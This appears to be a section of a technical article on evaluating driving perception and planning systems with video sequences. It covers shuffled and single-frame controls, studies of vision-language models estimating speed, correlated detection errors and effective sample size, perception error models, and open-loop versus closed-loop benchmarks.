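A system can pass a sequence test without combining information across frames. If a pedestrian stands in plain view in every frame of a clip, a single-frame detector finds her each time, so passing the test is no evidence that the system can track anyone over time.

### Did the system use the sequence?

To find out, a tester removes part of the input and runs the test again:

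| Control | What the system receives | What an unchanged score means |
|---|---|---|
| Single frame | Only the current frame | It didn't need the earlier frames |
| Shuffled frames | The current frame last, the earlier ones in random order | It didn't need their order |
| Frozen frame | The current frame, repeated | It didn't need any change between frames |
| No images | Only other inputs, such as the car's speed and route | It didn't need to see the scene |

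A lower score on a single frame is harder to interpret than an unchanged one. A model trained on five frames may do badly on one because it has never been given just one, even if the other four contain nothing useful. Training a second model on single frames gives a fairer baseline.

Shuffled frames still contain some information about motion. Suppose a car drives at 10 metres per second and its camera takes two frames per second. Five consecutive frames come from positions 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 metres along the road. In any order they still show 20 metres of road, so a model can detect that the car is moving, but not whether it is speeding up or slowing down. The tester also has to keep the timestamps in their original order, because a system that receives each frame with its own timestamp could put the frames back in order.

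Freezing the frame removes the remaining differences and changes the correct speed to zero, since a camera that delivers the same image five times isn't moving. A model that still reports 40 km/h is probably guessing from how the road looks. The tester also has to set the wheel-speed input to zero, or it will contradict the images. In the streaming tests described earlier, frozen scenes exposed a predictor that added movement where there was none.

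In *Speed in the Blind Spot*, Winter, Englmeier and Flohr (2026) applied two of these controls to vision-language models on nuScenes. They asked the models for the speed of a marked vehicle, the car's own speed, and the speed the car should have three seconds later. For each, the models chose between stopped, slow and moderate. They scored the answers by F1 (a combination of precision and recall), averaged over the three classes. Random guessing scores about 33%.

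Going from one frame to five gave no consistent improvement across the nine models that accept several images. The best score for the marked vehicle, 43.3%, came from a model that received a single frame. Shuffling the earlier frames usually made little difference either. Winter and colleagues then trained one model, Qwen3-VL, separately for each task:

| Task | Untrained, in order | Untrained, shuffled | Trained, in order | Trained, shuffled |
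|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own current speed | 40.9% | 40.1% | 89.5% | 86.4% |
| Own speed in three seconds | 51.4% | 51.3% | 72.4% | 72.2% |

The first row is unsurprising, because a model can estimate speed from shuffled frames. The second row is more informative, because it shows that almost none of the 21-point gain from training depends on the order of the frames. The order should help to predict the car's speed, since it alone shows whether the car is braking or accelerating.

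When asked for the future speed in km/h, the best model was off by 10.6 km/h on average. Two baselines that use no images have errors of 10.7 km/h (always answering with the median speed of the test set) and 4.1 km/h (assuming that the car keeps its true current speed). A sequence test should include such baselines, since a model that can't beat them has shown little understanding of motion.

The models contained more information about speed than their answers showed. A simple linear model could estimate the car's current speed from their internal activations to within 4.7 to 5.8 km/h on average, while the three models' own answers were off by 10.2 to 16.8 km/h. A failed test therefore doesn't prove that a model has no motion information, but a planner that relies on the model's answers can't use information that is only in its activations.

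Winter and colleagues also put the car's speed into the written prompt. The correct speed raised every model's score for current speed. When they gave a false speed, the median score fell to 11%, far below chance, so most models repeated the speed in the prompt even when the video contradicted it. Tests of any system that receives the car's speed as an input should include some clips with a wrong speed.

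If shuffling the frames doesn't change a system's score, either the test doesn't depend on their order or the system doesn't use it. *Breaking Down Video LLM Benchmarks* (2025) found that GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored about the same on several general video benchmarks after shuffling, and suggests that the benchmarks hardly test understanding of time. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) separated the two explanations by comparing different models on the same set of face videos. Qwen2.5-VL's score rose slightly after shuffling, from 0.245 to 0.251, while the scores of models that process only video fell sharply. The order of the frames was therefore useful, but Qwen2.5-VL did not use it. A tester can make the same comparison by including a system known to depend on order, such as a tracker.

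Without these controls, a high score is ambiguous. *Mind the Temporal Gap* (2026), a study of driving videos from the CARLA simulator, acknowledges that it has no single-frame or shuffled condition, so its trained models may have relied partly on the look of individual frames. An overall average can also hide a poor grasp of motion. In *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Sequential Driving Scenes?*, Brusnicki, Piccinini and Betz (2026) compared more than 25 models. The best answered 57% of questions correctly, against 65% for people under similar conditions. The models were good at detecting static objects but weak on how vehicles move. A single-frame control would also show how many of GRAPE-Bench's questions about driving need a video.

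**Driving without images.** The last control matters mainly for models that output a path or an answer in words, because a detector can't place boxes without images. Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, tried it on NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark for planners. NAVSIM gives the planner one recorded moment and scores its planned path for the next four seconds on collisions, progress and similar criteria, while the other road users follow their recorded movements.

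With cameras, their planner scored 93.7 out of 100 on the first version of NAVSIM. Without images it scored 72.9. When the researchers replaced the images with stored camera data from up to ten earlier drives past the same place, the score rose to 91.1, although this data contains only the road layout and not the current traffic. The planner did so well without current images partly because its other inputs include the car's speed and acceleration, which often indicate that the human driver had already begun to brake. It also drove more cautiously. Even the version with cameras receives images from only one moment, so a planner can score 93.7 without a sequence of images.

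NAVSIM was meant to avoid a weakness of older tests. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) reports that earlier researchers had found that removing the perception input barely changed planners' scores on nuScenes recordings. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) attributes this to designs that give the planner direct access to data on the car's own motion, and adds a branch that has to plan from the scene alone.

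### How much evidence is a clip?

Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 20% of frames, like the two detectors, one with scattered misses and the other with consecutive ones. If misses were independent across frames, the probability of five in a row would be 0.2⁵ = 0.00032. If the five frames always failed together, it would be 0.2, or 625 times higher.

Real detectors are somewhere in between. A simple model has two states, detected and missed, and the state in the next frame depends only on the current one. If m is the miss rate and ρ the correlation between neighbouring frames, then:

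- probability of a miss after a miss = m + ρ × (1 − m)

For m = 0.2 and ρ = 0.9, this is 0.92, and the probability of five misses in a row is 0.2 × 0.92⁴, or 0.14. Correlation also reduces how much 1,000 frames reveal about the miss rate:

| Correlation ρ | Five misses in a row | Average run of misses | Independent frames that 1,000 frames are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00032 | 1.25 frames | 1,000 |
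| 0.5 | 0.026 | 2.5 frames | 333 |
| 0.9 | 0.14 | 12.5 frames | 53 |
| 0.95 | 0.17 | 25 frames | 26 |

The last column comes from the variance of an average. In this model, frames k steps apart have a correlation of ρᵏ. Each frame has neighbours on both sides, so the variance of the mean over n frames is larger than for independent frames by the factor 1 + 2ρ + 2ρ² + 2ρ³ + …, which adds up to (1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ). Dividing n by this factor gives the effective sample size:

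- effective number of frames ≈ n × (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

For ρ = 0.9 the factor is 19, so 1,000 frames are equivalent to about 53 independent ones. The standard error of the measured miss rate is then 5.5 percentage points, instead of the 1.3 points that a tester would calculate by treating the frames as independent. The formula holds for long clips and for averages such as recall. It doesn't apply to the longest gap, which depends on rare events.

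Even 53 is too high for a real clip. In the model, frames far enough apart are practically independent, but in a recording they still show the same pedestrian in the same coat on the same street. Filming her for another minute gives the tester almost no information about people in other coats.

The safer method treats each clip as one unit. The tester calculates the result for each clip, draws as many clips as the original set contains, at random with replacement, and recomputes the overall score. After a few thousand repetitions, the spread of these scores shows the uncertainty. If several clips come from one drive, the tester should draw whole drives, because clips from the same drive share the weather, the camera and often the same cars.

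Winter and colleagues tested current speed on 5,419 samples from only 150 scenes. For an accuracy of 50%, the standard error would be 0.7 percentage points if all samples were independent and 4.1 points if each scene counted as one sample. Comparing two models on the same scenes is more precise, since the easy and difficult scenes are the same for both.

If a system passes n independent clips without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Passing a hundred clips therefore only rules out a failure rate above roughly 3% per clip. To rule out a rate above one in 1,000, the tester needs about 3,000 clips, all passed and all chosen at random from the conditions in which the car will drive.

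Correlation between frames also affects how testers separate training data from test data. If they randomly assign 80% of frames to training and 20% to testing, a test frame in the middle of a clip has a 96% chance of having at least one direct neighbour in the training set, and a model trained on that neighbour has practically seen the test image before. Testers must therefore assign whole clips to one set or the other, and preferably whole drives, since two clips recorded a minute apart can show the same lorry ahead. The same applies to the clips engineers use to choose confidence thresholds or tracker settings.

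A stricter split separates training and test data by location. Löwens and colleagues removed Pittsburgh from the training data of their camera-based planner and tested it only there. Its score on the second version of NAVSIM rose from 39.0 to 42.7, so the planner wasn't relying on memorised streets. This split doesn't fix the benchmark itself, because a planner in an unfamiliar city can still see the road layout and ignore the traffic.

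### Scattered and consecutive errors in video retrieval

An experiment from June 2026 compares independent and temporally correlated perception errors directly, though its task is retrieval, not driving. Yao, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Driving Video Retrieval for Complex Queries with Structured Grounding*, built a search engine for dashcam videos. It answers queries such as "truck cut in" partly by applying rules to the tracked objects in each video. The researchers damaged the stored tracks and counted how often at least one correct video was still among the first ten results:

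| Damage to the tracks | 25% affected | 50% affected |
|---|---|---|
| Detections removed at random | 71.2% | 70.2% |
| Same share of each object's detections removed in one block | 67.5% | 64.2% |
| Tracks interrupted for 10 frames | 71.7% | 69.8% |
| Tracks interrupted for 20 frames | 70.7% | 64.2% |

With undamaged tracks, the figure was 73.2%. Removing half of the detections at random lowered it by 3 points, while removing half of each object's detections in one block lowered it by 9. A truck cutting in is still recognisable from every second detection, but one long gap can cover the whole manoeuvre.

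The comparison used only 41 queries, so 9 points correspond to fewer than four of them, and results varied by about 2 points between random repetitions. But Yao and colleagues left the system's two other search methods undamaged, which probably reduced the effect. The study supports the general point that the arrangement of errors matters at an equal error rate, but it can't show how a car would react to a gap.

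### From perception errors to collisions

To learn how a car would react, a tester can measure a perception system's errors on recordings and reproduce them in a driving simulator. Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, call the component that does this a perception error model. It replaces the sensors and the perception software, so the simulator doesn't have to generate realistic images. They built one for Apollo in four steps:

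1. They replayed nuScenes recordings through Apollo's perception software and matched its objects with the labels.
2. They divided the surroundings into zones, each 10 metres deep and 30 degrees wide, and sorted the labelled objects by zone and by how much of each was visible.
3. For every combination, they estimated how often objects went from detected to missed and back, and how far the reported positions were off. Zones with little data borrowed from their neighbours.
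4. In the simulator, the model took the true list of objects, deleted or displaced some of them accordingly, and passed the result to Apollo's planner.

Step 3 uses the same two-state model as the calculation above, which gives the errors a realistic duration. Suppose that in one zone a detected object is lost in the next step with a probability of 0.2, and a missed one is found again with a probability of 0.8. In another zone the probabilities are 0.02 and 0.08. Objects are detected 80% of the time in both zones, but an average gap lasts 1.25 steps in the first and 12.5 in the second. A model that used only the detection rate would produce short gaps in both.

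The researchers ran three scenarios 500 times for each set of sensors. The table gives the share of runs in which the car came within one metre of the pedestrian or vehicle, which they consider as serious as a collision:

| Scenario | Camera | Lidar | Camera, lidar and radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps into the road | 99.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Slower vehicle ahead | 61.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Both together | 59.0% | 0% | 0% |

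The camera system detected the pedestrian about as often as the other two. It failed because it put her in the wrong place, so the planner didn't recognise that she was in the car's path. Detection rate alone therefore didn't reveal the problem. Piazzoni and colleagues argue that IoU and mAP have related weaknesses, because they ignore how long an error lasts, whether a box is too near or too far, and whether the object matters to the planner. Adding a slower vehicle made the pedestrian scenario safer, since the car was driving more slowly when she appeared.

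Part of the contrast comes from how the researchers counted detections. They counted a detected object as a match if it was within 10 metres of its label, whereas the nuScenes benchmark uses limits of 0.5 to 4 metres. A stricter limit would have turned some of the camera's position errors into misses. The experiment is also better evidence about position errors than about long gaps, which the researchers didn't identify as the cause.

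The model also never adds a false object or changes an object's class, so it couldn't reproduce the changing labels before the Tempe crash. nuScenes has only two labelled frames per second, so a brief miss looks the same in the data as one of nearly half a second. Nobody compared the simulated driving with that of a real car with the same sensors. A tester can still use such a model to find which errors the planner tolerates, for example by lengthening the misses until the car no longer brakes in time, and then base the limits for sequence tests on the results.

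### Recordings and closed-loop tests

The planner that drove from memories also shows how much the result can depend on the type of test. These are its scores on other benchmarks, which use different scales and are comparable only within a row:

| Test | With cameras | Without images | With memories |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealEngine, open-loop | 86.6 | 65.6 | 87.1 |
| RealEngine, closed-loop | 88.2 | 55.1 | 72.3 |
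| RealEngine, with added road users | 53.8 | 39.2 | 28.1 |
| Bench2Drive, closed-loop | 61.0 | 11.6 | 34.7 |
| HUGSIM, closed-loop | 36.4 | 29.1 | 32.2 |

The tests in the first two rows use the same 14 scenes, and the other road users don't react to the car in either. In the open-loop test, the planner without a view of the traffic did slightly better than the one with cameras. In the closed-loop test, it fell 16 points behind. Löwens and colleagues attribute this to the car's speed and acceleration, which in the closed-loop test came from the human driver only at the first step and resulted from the planner's own decisions after that. When RealEngine added road users who weren't in the original scene, the planner with memories lost most of its remaining score, mainly through collisions.

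Some failures can't occur when a test replays a recording. In *DriveE2E* (2025), a closed-loop benchmark, the planner VAD accelerated so slowly on a straight road that the vehicle behind hit it. In a replay, the car behind keeps the distance it kept from the original driver, whatever the planner outputs.

But a closed-loop test can still be undemanding. HUGSIM runs in closed loop for up to 56 seconds, yet the planner with memories scored within about 4 points of the one with cameras. HUGSIM's 87 scenarios come from only 12 routes, most of them straight. On Bench2Drive, the planner with memories finished 21 of 220 routes without an infraction. It completed all five routes where another vehicle merges onto a motorway, because it had learned to always slow down at that spot. A tester who looked only at the outcome would think it had noticed the other vehicle.

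This is the best argument for keeping recorded sequences. A test on the perception outputs shows directly whether the system detected the merging vehicle, at what distance, and whether it got the class and size right. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* cites a testing framework from the US road safety agency NHTSA for the same point, that the car's path alone doesn't show these things.

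Recordings are also repeatable. In a closed-loop test, two versions of the software receive different images as soon as one brakes earlier than the other, so an engineer can no longer compare them frame by frame. The recorded car can't react, but engineers can still use a replay to find which component failed. If a car hits a pedestrian in a closed-loop test, the engineer can replay the saved sensor data through the perception system alone to find out whether the detector missed her or the planner didn't respond to her.
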